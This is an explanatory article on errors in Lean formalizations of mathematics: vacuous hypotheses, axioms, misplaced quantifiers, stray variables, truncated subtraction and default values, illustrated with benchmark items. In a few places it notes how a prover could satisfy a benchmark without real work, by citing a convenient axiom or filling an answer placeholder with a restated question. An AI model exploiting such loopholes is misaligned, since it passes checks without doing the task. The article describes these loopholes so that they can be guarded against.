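Research papers rely on earlier papers, and much of that earlier work is not in Mathlib. To formalize a new result without first formalizing everything behind it, an author can assume the older theorems as hypotheses. If L₁ to Lₖ are the borrowed theorems and T is the new one, Lean then checks

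if L₁ and … and Lₖ, then T.

Each L here is a complete claim with no free variables, unlike "n is positive", so it is either true or false. If even one L is mistranslated into a false claim, the theorem is vacuous, even if that L doesn't contradict any of the others.

Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) discuss this risk in detail in *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*. The conjecture is about positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a class of curved spaces whose dimension is a multiple of 4. It states that every complete, connected one is, up to scale, a Wolf space, one of a known family of highly symmetric examples. The paper proves the conjecture up to dimension 56, or quaternionic dimension 14, and formalizes part of the result in about 240,000 lines of Lean. The main formal theorem concludes that these spaces are symmetric. It assumes 16 results from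 the literature for quaternionic dimensions up to 12, and 17 for quaternionic dimensions 13 and 14.

They call vacuity the most important failure that a successful check cannot exclude, and they see two ways it could happen. A borrowed result could be false as formalized, which would make one of the theorem's hypotheses false. The definitions could also be at fault. The project adds about 500 of them to Mathlib, and if those for the geometric objects contain an impossible requirement, the theorem applies to no space at all. Building one Wolf space in Lean would rule this out, at least in that space's dimension, but the team has not done so. They formalized only the symmetry result, so they never had to define the Wolf spaces, which saved work but left them without an example. They now consider constructing the Wolf spaces more important than reducing the number of borrowed results.

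The team looked for false hypotheses by using the fact that a contradiction proves everything. At an earlier stage, the project relied on 48 borrowed results. The team had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying either to prove the conjecture in quaternionic dimension 15, which they believed was out of reach, or to refute one of the 48. A proof in dimension 15 would most likely have meant that the assumptions contradicted each other. The agent did not find one, but it found that two of the borrowed results were wrong. One was a correct translation of a mistaken statement in the literature, and the other did not match its source. The team corrected both and then proved many of the borrowed results in Lean, which reduced the number still assumed to 17.

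A Lean proof of a borrowed result shows that the result is true as formalized. Daura Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that the formal version may still differ from the published one. But a proved result is no longer a hypothesis, so it can't make the main theorem vacuous.

They also argue that the formal proof follows the informal one, which would be unlikely if the translation had distorted the underlying concepts. The two errors show the limits of this argument. Strictly speaking, any theorem that assumed either of those results was vacuous until the team corrected that result, although they thought a formal contradiction would have been hard to derive. A proof will still look normal if it uses a false general claim only in cases where the claim is true. Its resemblance to the informal argument is therefore better evidence that an error could be repaired than that there is no error. The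 team expects any remaining errors to be fixable, and thinks a serious one is no more likely than a mistake in the informal proof.

### Why axioms are worse

The LeBrun–Salamon team could have declared the borrowed results as axioms. They made it a rule not to: every borrowed result had to be a hypothesis of the final theorem, and the project had to compile with only Lean's three standard axioms. The impossible hypothesis from FormalMATH shows the difference if it is turned into an axiom:

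```lean
axiom a : ℕ → ℕ
axiom ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

The proof is the same as before, but `anything` has no hypotheses. It proves every proposition P, so we can use it to prove any later theorem in this file or in a file that imports it. By contrast, nobody can apply `algebra_56552` to a sequence, because no sequence satisfies `ha`.

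A contradictory hypothesis can still spread to other theorems, but only through assumptions that readers can see in their statements. The hypotheses of a vacuous theorem can't be proved outright, so an author who uses it to prove another theorem has to assume them again, or assume something else that implies them, which makes the new theorem vacuous too.

Even a true axiom can let a prover skip the intended proof in a benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of an axiom that if a > −1, then −a/(1 + a) > −1. This is true, since adding 1 to both sides of the conclusion gives 1/(1 + a) > 0. But if the problem is to prove a claim like this, a prover can simply cite the axiom.

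They give a similar warning about `sorry`. If a statement's only proof is `sorry`, later theorems can still cite it as if it were proved. Citing a vacuous statement this way does no damage, because the statement is true and its hypotheses can't all be satisfied, but a false statement acts as a false axiom. They therefore recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which records a statement and checks that it is well formed without letting anything else cite it.

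### When the contradiction is the theorem

Some theorems are supposed to have contradictory hypotheses. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. One way to state it in Lean is to assume a solution and conclude `False`:

```lean
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (h : a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n) : False
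```

No numbers satisfy all five hypotheses, which makes this theorem vacuous by the definition used so far, but that impossibility is what Fermat claimed. Since Lean defines "not P" as "P implies `False`", an author can move `h` to the right of the colon and get the same theorem with the goal `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`. The remaining four hypotheses are easy to satisfy, for example with n = 3 and a = b = c = 1.

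This suggests that we can tell an intended contradiction from an accidental one by moving the condition the theorem is supposed to rule out into the goal as a negation. The theorem is sound if the new goal is what the author meant to claim and the remaining hypotheses can all be satisfied together. `algebra_56552` fails this test. Moving `ha` into the goal gives "no sequence satisfies `ha`", which is true, but the author meant to prove something about a sequence that exists. That sequence begins 2, 2, 6, 12 and meets the condition in `ha` for every n except 0.

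Checking for a witness matters in non-existence theorems too, because their hypotheses can also contradict each other by accident. If `fermat` contained `a < 0` by mistake, `False` would follow immediately, since no natural number is negative, but the statement would still look like Fermat's Last Theorem. With `h` moved into the goal, the check would reveal the mistake, because the remaining hypotheses would have no witness.

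Hypotheses sometimes contradict each other by design. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard includes a research-level example, a theorem that John Pardon proved in 2013. The theorem is that the p-adic integers, a number system built from the powers of a prime p, cannot act continuously and faithfully on a connected three-dimensional manifold. An action assigns to each p-adic integer a way of moving the points of the space, and it is faithful if only 0 leaves every point where it is. The Lean version assumes such an action and has the goal `False`. Without faithfulness, the hypotheses are consistent, because they hold when every p-adic integer leaves every point of ordinary three-dimensional space fixed. Axiom Math's prover has proved the theorem.

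A theorem can have deliberately contradictory hypotheses even when its goal is not `False`. Daura Serrano and colleagues begin their proof by supposing that the LeBrun–Salamon conjecture has a counterexample and choosing one with the smallest possible dimension. Their first theorem shows that its symmetry group has rank at most 1, meaning roughly that it allows at most one independent kind of rotation. Later they show that in quaternionic dimensions up to 14 the rank must be greater than 1, so no counterexample exists there. In those dimensions nothing satisfies the hypotheses of the first theorem, as happens with such lemmas in any successful proof by minimal counterexample.

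The same test works here. Moving "M is not a Wolf space" into the goal and the bound on the rank into the hypotheses turns the lemma into a positive statement that if the conjecture holds in all smaller dimensions and the symmetry group of M has rank at least 2, then M is a Wolf space. This version has witnesses, such as the quaternionic projective spaces, which are Wolf spaces with symmetry groups of rank 2 or more.

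## Which quantifier errors change what is proved?

A statement can contain every condition it needs and still be wrong because a "for all" or "there exists" is misplaced. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sort translation errors into 28 categories and put misused quantifiers among the errors of logical structure, in which each proposition is correct but the logic connecting them is not.

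The commonest textbook example is a change of order. Compare two claims about natural numbers:

- For every x there is a y with y > x.
- There is a y such that, for every x, y > x.

The claim "for every number x, there is a number y such that y > x" is true, since y can be x + 1. The claim "there is a number y such that, for every number x, y > x" is false, because y would have to be larger than itself. In the first claim, "there is a number y" comes after "for every number x", so y may depend on x. In the second, it comes before, so a single y has to work for every x.

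The single-y version always implies the other one, whatever the relation R between x and y:

```lean
example (R : ℕ → ℕ → Prop) (h : ∃ y, ∀ x, R x y) :
    ∀ x, ∃ y, R x y := by
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := h
  exact fun x => ⟨y, hy x⟩
```

If a single y works for every x, then for each x there is a y that works, because the same y can be used each time. The converse is false in general. For example, every natural number x has some natural number y with y > x, but no single y is greater than every x.

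Polarity reverses the effect in a hypothesis. A theorem that assumes "for every x there is a larger y" assumes something true, and the assumption does no harm. With the order swapped, the assumption is contradictory and the theorem is vacuous:

```lean
theorem unbounded (h : ∃ y : ℕ, ∀ x : ℕ, x < y) : 0 = 1 := by
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := h
  exact absurd (hy y) (Nat.lt_irrefl y)
```

| Place | Intended | Written | Effect on the theorem |
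|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | ∀x ∃y | ∃y ∀x | Stronger: harder, or false |
| Goal | ∃y ∀x | ∀x ∃y | Weaker: easier, often trivial |
| Hypothesis | ∀x ∃y | ∃y ∀x | Weaker: easier, or vacuous |
| Hypothesis | ∃y ∀x | ∀x ∃y | Stronger: harder, or false |

### Continuity, maxima and bounds

A function f is continuous at a point a if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − f(a)| < ε whenever |x − a| < δ. The choice of δ depends on ε, so for f(x) = 2x, δ = ε/2 works. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give "there is a δ such that for every ε" as a typical wrong order. This order requires |f(x) − f(a)| to be smaller than every positive number for all x within δ of a, so f must be constant near a. A goal stated this way is false for f(x) = 2x.

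A continuity hypothesis with its quantifiers in the wrong order can make a theorem vacuous. The intermediate value theorem assumes that f is continuous on the real line and that f(0) < c < f(1), and concludes that f takes the value c between 0 and 1. If the continuity hypothesis has the wrong order at every point, f is constant near every point and therefore constant on the whole line. Then f(0) = f(1), which contradicts f(0) < f(1), so no function satisfies the hypotheses.

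The opposite swap gives a trivial theorem. The extreme value theorem is that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set K attains its maximum, so there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give a version with the quantifiers swapped. The last line below proves it:

```lean
theorem evt_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
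    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

For each y, the proof chooses x = y. It uses neither compactness nor continuity, so it would also work for f(x) = x on the open interval (0, 1), where f has no maximum.

In some theorems, the conclusion does little more than change the order of the quantifiers in the hypothesis. The Banach–Steinhaus theorem concerns a family of bounded linear maps Tᵢ on a complete normed space. The hypothesis is that for every x there is an M that bounds the lengths of all the vectors Tᵢx. The conclusion is that there is an M that works for every x of length at most 1. Moving "there is an M" after "for every x" turns the conclusion into a special case of the hypothesis.

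Mohammad and Sheikh describe a machine translation of this theorem that swapped the quantifiers in the conclusion, and they report a family of maps that satisfies the hypothesis but not the swapped conclusion. No such family can exist if the swap was the only error, because the theorem's original conclusion begins with "there is an M", and moving that phrase inwards only weakens it.

### When the order makes no difference

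Swapping two adjacent "for all"s, or two adjacent "there exists"s, does not change what a statement means. The order of "for all x" and "there exists y" also makes no difference to the truth of a statement about "y > x" if x ranges over a finite set of numbers, because y can be one more than the largest of them.

Nor does it matter when the two variables never occur in the same condition. This affects an example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who contrast these two formulas to illustrate logic errors such as wrong quantifier scope:

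- ∀x (P(x) → ∃y Q(y))
- ∃y ∀x (P(x) → Q(y))

The formulas ∃y ∀x (P(x) → Q(y)) and ∀x (P(x) → ∃y Q(y)) are equivalent in ordinary (classical) logic, as long as there is at least one possible value for y. Suppose the first holds. Its y satisfies Q whenever some x satisfies P, so the second holds too. Now suppose the second holds. If some x satisfies P, there is a y with Q(y), and that y works for every x because Q(y) doesn't mention x. If no x satisfies P, any y works, since P(x) → Q(y) is true for every x.

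The example would show a real error if Q also depended on x. If P is always true and Q(x, y) is "y > x", the two formulas become the claims about natural numbers at the start of this section.

### "There is an x such that if …"

In the last step of that proof, y satisfied an "if" statement only because the "if" part was false. The same thing can make an existence claim worthless. Here is an attempt to state that there is an even prime above 2, which is false:

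```lean
theorem even_prime : ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p → 2 < p ∧ Even p :=
  ⟨1, fun h => absurd h Nat.not_prime_one⟩
```

The witness is 1. Since 1 is not prime, "if 1 is prime, then 1 is even and greater than 2" is true. Any other number that isn't prime would also work.

"There is an x such that if P(x) then Q(x)" means only that some x fails P or some x satisfies Q. It implies that some x satisfies Q only when everything in the domain satisfies P.

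The drinker paradox is an extreme case. In every nonempty bar, there is somebody such that, if that person is drinking, everybody is drinking. If everybody is drinking, choose anyone. If somebody isn't, choose that person, and the conditional is true because its "if" part is false. The claim sounds absurd because "if" in English suggests that one person's drinking makes the others drink.

The correct form of "some P is Q" uses "and": there is an x such that P(x) and Q(x). The correct form of "every P is Q" uses "if": for all x, if P(x) then Q(x). Using "and" in the second form is also an error, since "for all p, p is prime and p > 0" claims that every number is prime. If that claim is the goal, the goal is false, and if it is a hypothesis, the theorem is vacuous. Lean's abbreviations prevent both mistakes for simple conditions: `∃ p > 2, …` expands to a statement with "and", and `∀ p > 2,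 …` to one with "if".

### Variables that nobody pinned down

Lean applies "for all" to every variable before the colon, so the formal statement is wrong if one of those variables is meant to stand for a particular value or for some value yet to be found.

The "+ C" in calculus is an example. If F and G have the same derivative on the real line, then there is a constant C such that G(x) = F(x) + C for every x. Swapping the quantifiers gives the claim that for every x there is such a C, which is true of any two functions because C can be G(x) − F(x). A theorem in ProverBench equates an integral with a function value plus C, for every C, as participants noted in *ProverBench*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started on the Lean community's forum. The theorem is false because the integral in Lean is a definite integral, which is a single number, while the right side changes with C.

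An undeclared name can have the same effect. By default, Lean turns such a name into a new variable instead of reporting an error. Another ProverBench problem is to show that no number of the form 4kxy − 1 divides xᵐ + yⁿ, for positive integers x, y, k, m and n. The Lean version has a hypothesis that some z equals xᵐ + yⁿ, and the goal is that 4kxy − 1 does not divide z. But the z in the hypothesis exists only inside that hypothesis, so the z in the goal is a new variable that can be any positive integer.

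Niels Voss refuted the theorem in the same discussion by setting the five original variables to 1 and z to 3. Then 4kxy − 1 is 3, which divides z but not the actual sum, 2. A stray variable can also be harmless. In a problem on the derivative of eˣ at x = e, Lean parsed the second `e` as an arbitrary real number, but Alex Meiburg noted that the theorem is still correct "by accident", since the formula holds at every point.

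For a variable with a definition, such as z = xᵐ + yⁿ, either quantifier will do if the defining equation is there. These three claims are equivalent:

- For all z, if z = xᵐ + yⁿ, then 4kxy − 1 does not divide z.
- There is a z such that z = xᵐ + yⁿ and 4kxy − 1 does not divide z.
- 4kxy − 1 does not divide xᵐ + yⁿ.

Without the equation, the version with "for all" becomes too strong and the version with "there is" becomes too weak.

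The ProverBench problem about x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, whose Lean version leaves u free where the source has u = y − 2x, has a similar error in n. Substituting y = u + 2x gives the Pell equation u² − 3x² = 1, whose integer solutions satisfy u + x√3 = ±(2 + √3)ⁿ for some integer n. In Lean, n is one of the variables before the colon, so the theorem requires each solution to satisfy this formula for every n. That is false even with u and the swapped variables in the source formula corrected. For example, x = 0 and y = 1 give u + x√3 = 1, which satisfies the formula for n = 0 but not for n = 1.

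Changing "for every n" to "there is an n" does not fully correct the Lean version, because it takes n from the natural numbers. The solution x = −1, y = 0 gives 2 − √3, which is (2 + √3)⁻¹ and so requires n = −1. The solution x = 0, y = −1 gives −1, which needs the minus sign. A faithful statement is that integers x and y satisfy the equation if and only if there is an integer n with (y − 2x) + x√3 = ±(2 + √3)ⁿ.

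A variable's declaration can also be far from the theorem, because Lean lets authors declare a variable once and use it in all the theorems that follow. The set V of vertices was declared this way in *Erdős Problem 944*, which *Formal Conjectures* lists as a case of incorrect quantification. The problem asks, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, for a suitable graph whose chromatic number (the number of colours needed to give neighbouring vertices different colours) is k. With V fixed in advance, the same vertices had to be used for every k, but no graph on ten vertices needs eleven colours. The correction puts "there is a V" after "for every k and r".

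Misplaced brackets can hide a change in quantifier order. Erdős Problem 1054 concerns whether the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite for a particular function f, meaning that for every bound M, infinitely many n satisfy f(n)/n > M. The first Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* had "= ∞" inside the brackets of the upper limit. Lean accepted this because an upper limit is also defined for propositions, where it means "true for infinitely many n". The question became whether there are infinitely many n for which f(n)/n exceeds every M. Each f(n) is finite, so the answer is no.

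### Infinitely many pairs, or the same pair again

"Infinitely many n satisfy P" means that for every N there is an n > N with P(n). Putting "there is an n" before "for every N" would require a single n larger than every N, which is impossible. Changing the statement to "there is an N such that for every n > N, P(n) holds" gives the usual meaning of "all sufficiently large n satisfy P". Infinitely many n are even, but not all sufficiently large n are.

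A ProverBench problem called `number_theory__p26` leaves out any such condition. The informal claim is that for any real number α, there are infinitely many pairs of positive integers (p, q) with

|α − p/q| < 1/q².

The Lean version states that there are p and q with q > 0 such that, for every n > 0, there are pₙ and qₙ with qₙ > 0 and |α − pₙ/qₙ| < 1/qₙ². Voss pointed out that p and q are never used, and that the same pₙ and qₙ can work for every n. The subscripts in `p_n` and `q_n` are only part of the names, though they suggest a sequence of different pairs.

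Whether the theorem can be proved for every α depends on the type of pₙ. If pₙ can be any integer, the theorem is trivial, because taking qₙ = 1 and pₙ as α rounded down makes the difference less than 1, as required. If pₙ has to be a natural number, the same pair works when α ≥ 0, and pₙ = 0 with qₙ = 1 works when α is between −1 and 0. For α ≤ −1 the theorem is false, because |α − pₙ/qₙ| is at least 1 and 1/qₙ² is at most 1.

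The source claim is itself false. Voss's counterexample is α = −2, where the difference is always more than 2. The claim fails for every α ≤ 0 and holds for every α > 0. When α is a positive fraction a/b, the pairs (a, b), (2a, 2b), (3a, 3b), … all give a difference of 0, which is probably not what the author intended. When α is positive and irrational, the claim follows from a theorem of Dirichlet. A good formal version would assume that α is irrational, allow p to be any integer, and require that for every N there is a pair with q > N.

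The unused n was a warning sign. Ammanamanchi and colleagues have a checker that flags variables a statement introduces but never uses, and they suggest copying errors and incomplete translation as common causes. An unused variable doesn't affect whether a statement is true if the variable's type has at least one element, because "for all n, 2 + 2 = 4" and "there is an n such that 2 + 2 = 4" both mean 2 + 2 = 4. The problem is usually a missing condition that should have contained the variable. The checker would not flag u in the Pell problem, since the goal uses u.

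### How small is "sufficiently small"?

Erdős Problem 728 is about natural numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The original Lean version asked whether, for all positive ε and C, there are such numbers with n > 0, a and b both greater than εn, and

a + b > n + C log n.

Such a, b and n exist, and finding them takes no new mathematics. When n = 1, the logarithm is 0, so C has no effect. For any whole number m > ε, let a = m and b = m + 1. Then a + b − n = 2m, and (2m)!/(m!·(m + 1)!) is a Catalan number and therefore whole. Different values of m give infinitely many solutions, so asking for infinitely many would not have made the problem harder.

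According to *Formal Conjectures*, the fault was in the informal source, which left out an upper bound on a + b and the requirement that ε be sufficiently small. The corrected version adds a second constant C′ > C and the condition a + b < n + C′ log n. This excludes n = 1, where a + b would have to be both above and below 1. The upper bound is also why ε has to be small. If ε = 1, C = 1 and C′ = 2, then a + b must be more than 2n but less than n + 2 log n, which is impossible for every positive n.

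"For sufficiently small ε" means that there is an ε₀ > 0 such that the claim holds for every positive ε < ε₀. The phrase is compatible with more than one position for these two quantifiers, so a translator has to decide where to put them. The corrected Lean version puts them before "for all C and C′", so one ε₀ must work for all constants. Putting them afterwards would give a weaker claim, because ε₀ could then depend on C and C′.

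### Questions that ask for an answer

Many problems ask for all the numbers with some property P, and an obvious translation is that there is a set S containing exactly those numbers. It is trivial for every P:

```lean
theorem find_all (P : ℕ → Prop) :
    ∃ S : Set ℕ, ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ P x :=
  ⟨{x | P x}, fun _ => Iff.rfl⟩
```

The proof's answer to "Which numbers satisfy P?" is "the numbers that satisfy P". Changing the order of the quantifiers cannot help, because the hard part is finding a useful description of S, and "there exists" requires only that S exist.

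The corrected miniF2F deals with this by leaving a `sorry` for the answer. *Formal Conjectures* puts the placeholder in a separate definition:

```lean
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
  sorry
```

A solver has to fill in both the value and the proof. The definition also fixes the type of the answer in advance. Otherwise a solver could complete `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry` with either the natural number 0 or the rational number 1, and the choice would change the meaning of the left side.

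A solver can still fill the placeholder by restating the question. Lean accepts "the least n that satisfies P" as a natural number, and to prove this answer correct, the solver only has to show that some n satisfies P. *Formal Conjectures* therefore relies on mathematicians, or AI systems capable of mathematical judgement, to decide whether an answer is meaningful.

In a yes-or-no question, the position of the answer placeholder can change what is proved. The collection used to write these questions as "P if and only if `answer(sorry)`", and solvers were supposed to replace the placeholder with `True` or `False`. Putting P itself there would give "P if and only if P", which is trivially true. Erdős Problem 274 asks whether a group can be split into more than one coset, all of different sizes, where a coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. The first Lean version declared the group G before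 the colon, so one answer had to be right for every group with more than one element. The group with two elements splits only into two single elements, which have the same size, so "yes" was unprovable even if some other group has such a splitting.

In the corrected version, the question is whether such a group exists. The collection now states P directly, and solvers can prove either P or its negation. The negation has to cover the whole theorem, including the variables before the colon. The negation of "every G has property S" is "some G lacks S". Negating only the goal gives "every G lacks S", which can be false even when the original theorem is false.

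## How do number types and conversions change a statement?

In Lean, `3 - 5` equals −2 if the numbers are integers and 0 if they are natural numbers. Every number has a type, such as ℕ for the natural numbers, ℤ for the integers or ℝ for the reals, and the type determines which function a symbol like `-` or `/` stands for. A formal statement can therefore match a textbook statement symbol for symbol and still make a different claim.

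### A value for every input

In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must return a natural number. Since 3 − 5 is normally negative, Lean returns 0. The Lean Language Reference calls this subtraction "truncated at 0". Mathlib similarly returns default values for division by zero and for roots and logarithms outside their usual domains. The Lean community calls these "junk values".

| Expression | Type | Value in Lean | Rule |
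|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − 10 | ℕ | 0 | Differences stop at 0 |
| 10 / 4 | ℕ | 2 | Division discards the remainder |
| −1 / 2 | ℤ | −1 | The remainder cannot be negative |
| 1 / 0 | ℕ, ℤ or ℝ | 0 | Anything divided by 0 is 0 |
| 7 mod 0 | ℕ or ℤ | 7 | n mod 0 is n |
| √(−4) | ℝ | 0 | Roots of negative numbers are 0 |
| log 0 | ℝ | 0 | Default value |
| log(−2) | ℝ | log 2 | The logarithm ignores the sign |

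The first two rows are examples from Lean's *Natural numbers*. The documentation for natural-number division on LeanSearch, a search engine for Lean's libraries, includes 5/0 = 0. The entries for −1/2 and log(−2) differ from what Ammanamanchi and colleagues write, which is that integer division rounds towards zero and that the logarithm of every negative number is 0. According to the source code on LeanSearch, integer division is Euclidean, so the remainder is never negative. Since −1 = 2 × (−1) + 1, −1/2 evaluates to −1.

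Joseph Myers explained the logarithm's default values for negative numbers in *Opaque junk values for partial functions*, a forum discussion started by Voss (2023). The default values of several real functions are the real parts of the corresponding complex functions. For example, the complex logarithm of −2 is log 2 + πi, whose real part is log 2, and the complex square root of −4 is 2i, whose real part is 0.

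### Why libraries choose default values

Lean's `/` agrees with ordinary division when the denominator is not zero and returns 0 when the denominator is zero, so 1/0 = 0. Defining a function by cases like this cannot introduce a contradiction. For example, multiplying both sides of 1/0 = 0 by 0 does not prove that 1 = 0. The right side becomes 0, but turning the left side, (1/0) × 0, into 1 requires the rule (a/b) × b = a. Mathlib's version of that rule has the hypothesis b ≠ 0, so it does not apply.

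Ordinary proofs also remain valid when division is extended to zero denominators. A contributor to *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion about the proof assistant Rocq, points out that a conventional proof already checks that each denominator is not zero, and the extended function has the usual value for those denominators. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, agrees that the definition is consistent but warns that it may not be suitable for a programming language, even if it is for a theorem prover.

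The main advantage is that users have fewer conditions to prove. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c in Lean, so nobody has to prove c ≠ 0 before using it. In the 2023 discussion, Sebastien Gouezel gave the example of changing variables in an integral. Mathlib sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0, so both sides of the formula are 0 when the function is not integrable, and users don't have to check integrability. Truncated subtraction also follows a useful rule, that a − b ≤ c exactly when a ≤ b + c. With a default value of 7 instead of 0, the rule would fail for a = 3, b = 5 and c = 1.

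The alternatives have costs too:

- **Let subtraction return an integer.** byorgey (2023), in *Subtracting natural numbers*, describes a language that does this. Students often define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1, and they are baffled when the language rejects it. The factorial function accepts only natural numbers, and n − 1 counts as an integer even when n is at least 1.
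- **Demand a proof.** In the proof assistant Agda, division takes a proof that the denominator is not zero as an extra input, according to a message quoted by Mario (2015), in *Adventures in Formalization 4*. Agda tries to find the proof by itself.
- **Return "no value".** The functions in mathlib's *Partial predecessor and partial subtraction on the natural numbers* return either a number or a marker that there is none. Every later step then has to deal with both cases.
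- **Change the logic.** Some logics have undefined terms, or a third truth value besides true and false. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that with three truth values even x = x would hold only for a defined x, and mathematicians would have to give up classical logic.

Reid Barton argued in the 2023 discussion that Mathlib's approach to division is wrong. He said that an author who writes a/b nearly always needs to know that b ≠ 0 anyway, and that if division took a proof of this as an input, automated tools could use the proof later. Patrick Johnson replied that such inputs would often make Lean's rewriting tactic fail.

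Voss proposed a compromise in which the default value exists but nobody can prove what it is, which would block theorems such as 1 − 2 = 3 − 6. Gabriel Ebner answered that this would reduce the number of strange theorems but not eliminate them. If all functions shared one hidden value, x/0 would provably equal x mod 0. Even with separate hidden values, anything true of every number would still be true of them, so (a/b)² + 1 > 0 would be provable even when b = 0.

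### When a missing guard does no harm

A guard is a side condition such as c ≠ 0 that keeps a function inside its usual domain. Without it, a "for all" claim also covers inputs at which the function returns a default value. If the claim holds for those inputs too, the omission changes nothing. Substituting the default value shows which case applies:

| Claim about all real numbers | An input outside the usual domain | Is a guard needed? |
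|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c | c = 0 gives 0 = 0 + 0 | No |
| (a/c) × c = a | c = 0 gives 0 = a | Yes |
| log(x²) = 2 log x | x = −3 gives log 9 = 2 log 3 | No |
| log(xy) = log x + log y | x = 0, y = 2 gives 0 = log 2 | Yes |
| √(xy) = √x × √y | x = y = −1 gives 1 = 0 | Yes |

The rule is reversed for existence claims. A missing guard is harmless there if the extra inputs fail the condition. If one of them satisfies it, that input is a witness that the author never intended, like n = 0 in Erdős Problem 480. Voss gave an example that looks alarming:

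```lean
theorem looks_square (n : ℕ) : ∃ k : ℕ, n / k = k :=
  ⟨0, Nat.div_zero n⟩
```

In ordinary arithmetic, n/k = k means n = k², so the theorem seems to mean that every natural number is a perfect square. The proof uses k = 0, which works because n/0 = 0 under the formal definition of division.

Default values can also make a true claim false. One textbook exercise is to prove that

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² ≤ (1·a₁² + … + n·aₙ²)(b₁²/1 + … + bₙ²/n).

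Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a Lean version that numbers the terms from 0 to n − 1 and uses those numbers as the weights. The first terms in the two brackets on the right are 0·a₀² and b₀²/0, both of which equal 0 in Lean. With n = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 1, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0. Using i + 1 instead of i as the weight would fix the statement.

### Subtraction that stops at zero

Problem 5164 in FormalMATH defines two sets of numbers:

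- M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a.
- N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b.

The task is to find how they are related. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1, which it gets from b = 2. The answer is that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version states this, but it makes every variable a natural number:

```lean
theorem quantitative_reasoning_zh_blue_41 :
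    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5} := by
  sorry
```

Lean works from left to right, so it subtracts 4b from b² before adding 5. For b = 1, 2 or 3, the difference should be negative, but Lean returns 0.

| b | b² − 4b + 5 with integers | b² − 4b + 5 with natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
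| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 |

N should be {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}, but in Lean it is {5, 10, 17, …}. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so 2 is in M but not in N, and the theorem is false. In Lean, N is a proper subset of M, which is the reverse of the intended relation.

Declaring x as an integer in both sets would fix the statement. Writing `b^2 + 5 - 4 * b` would also fix it, even with natural numbers, because b² + 5 is always greater than 4b.

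The error remained after several checks. In *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), language models translated each Lean statement back into ordinary language and compared it with the original problem. Provers then tried to prove the negation of each statement, and 12 experts at the level of olympiad medallists reviewed the remaining statements. Translating back is a weak check for this error, because a model that reads Lean's `-` as an ordinary minus sign reproduces the original problem.

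In another problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite, truncation excludes the correct answer. The problem is to find all positive integers k and n for which 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The only solution is k = 2 and n = 4, where the difference is 49 − 81 = −32 and the sum is 16 + 16 = 32. Natural-number subtraction truncates the difference to 0, which does not divide 32. The Lean theorem, which gives (2, 4) as the only solution, is therefore false.

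Truncation can also make a goal trivial:

```lean
theorem nonneg (a b : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a - b := Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof uses the fact that every natural number is at least 0. With integers, the claim fails for a = 3 and b = 5. The same one-step proof works for `0 ≤ a^2 + b^2 - 2*a*b`, whose proof over the integers uses (a − b)². The natural-number version does not establish that 2ab ≤ a² + b². An author who wants that inequality can state it without subtraction, as `2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2`, which has its usual meaning in ℕ.

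In a hypothesis, `a - b = 0` means a ≤ b instead of a = b, and `a - b < 0` is impossible, which makes the theorem vacuous. In a discussion started by Voss (2025), *Documenting lean pitfalls*, Terence Tao suggested avoiding many such subtractions by proving P(n + 1) for every n, instead of proving P(n) for every n ≥ 1 and having to deal with n − 1. Voss's guide to common pitfalls, now on the Lean community's website, includes this advice along with warnings about integer division, automatic variables and other default values.

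### Converting before or after the calculation

A coercion is a type conversion that Lean inserts automatically, for example when a natural number appears where an integer is required (Lean Language Reference, *Coercions*). When an expression's type differs from the expected one, Lean tries a coercion before it reports an error (Lean Language Reference, *Coercing Between Types*).

Converting a single natural number to an integer or a real number does not change its value. But in a calculation, the result can depend on whether Lean converts the numbers first or the answer afterwards:

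| Lean expression | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `(1 / 2 : ℝ)` | 1 and 2 become real, then Lean divides | 0.5 |
| `((1 / 2 : ℕ) : ℝ)` | Lean divides, then the result 0 becomes real | 0 |
| `(3 - 5 : ℤ)` | 3 and 5 become integers, then Lean subtracts | −2 |
| `((3 - 5 : ℕ) : ℤ)` | Lean subtracts, then the result 0 becomes an integer | 0 |

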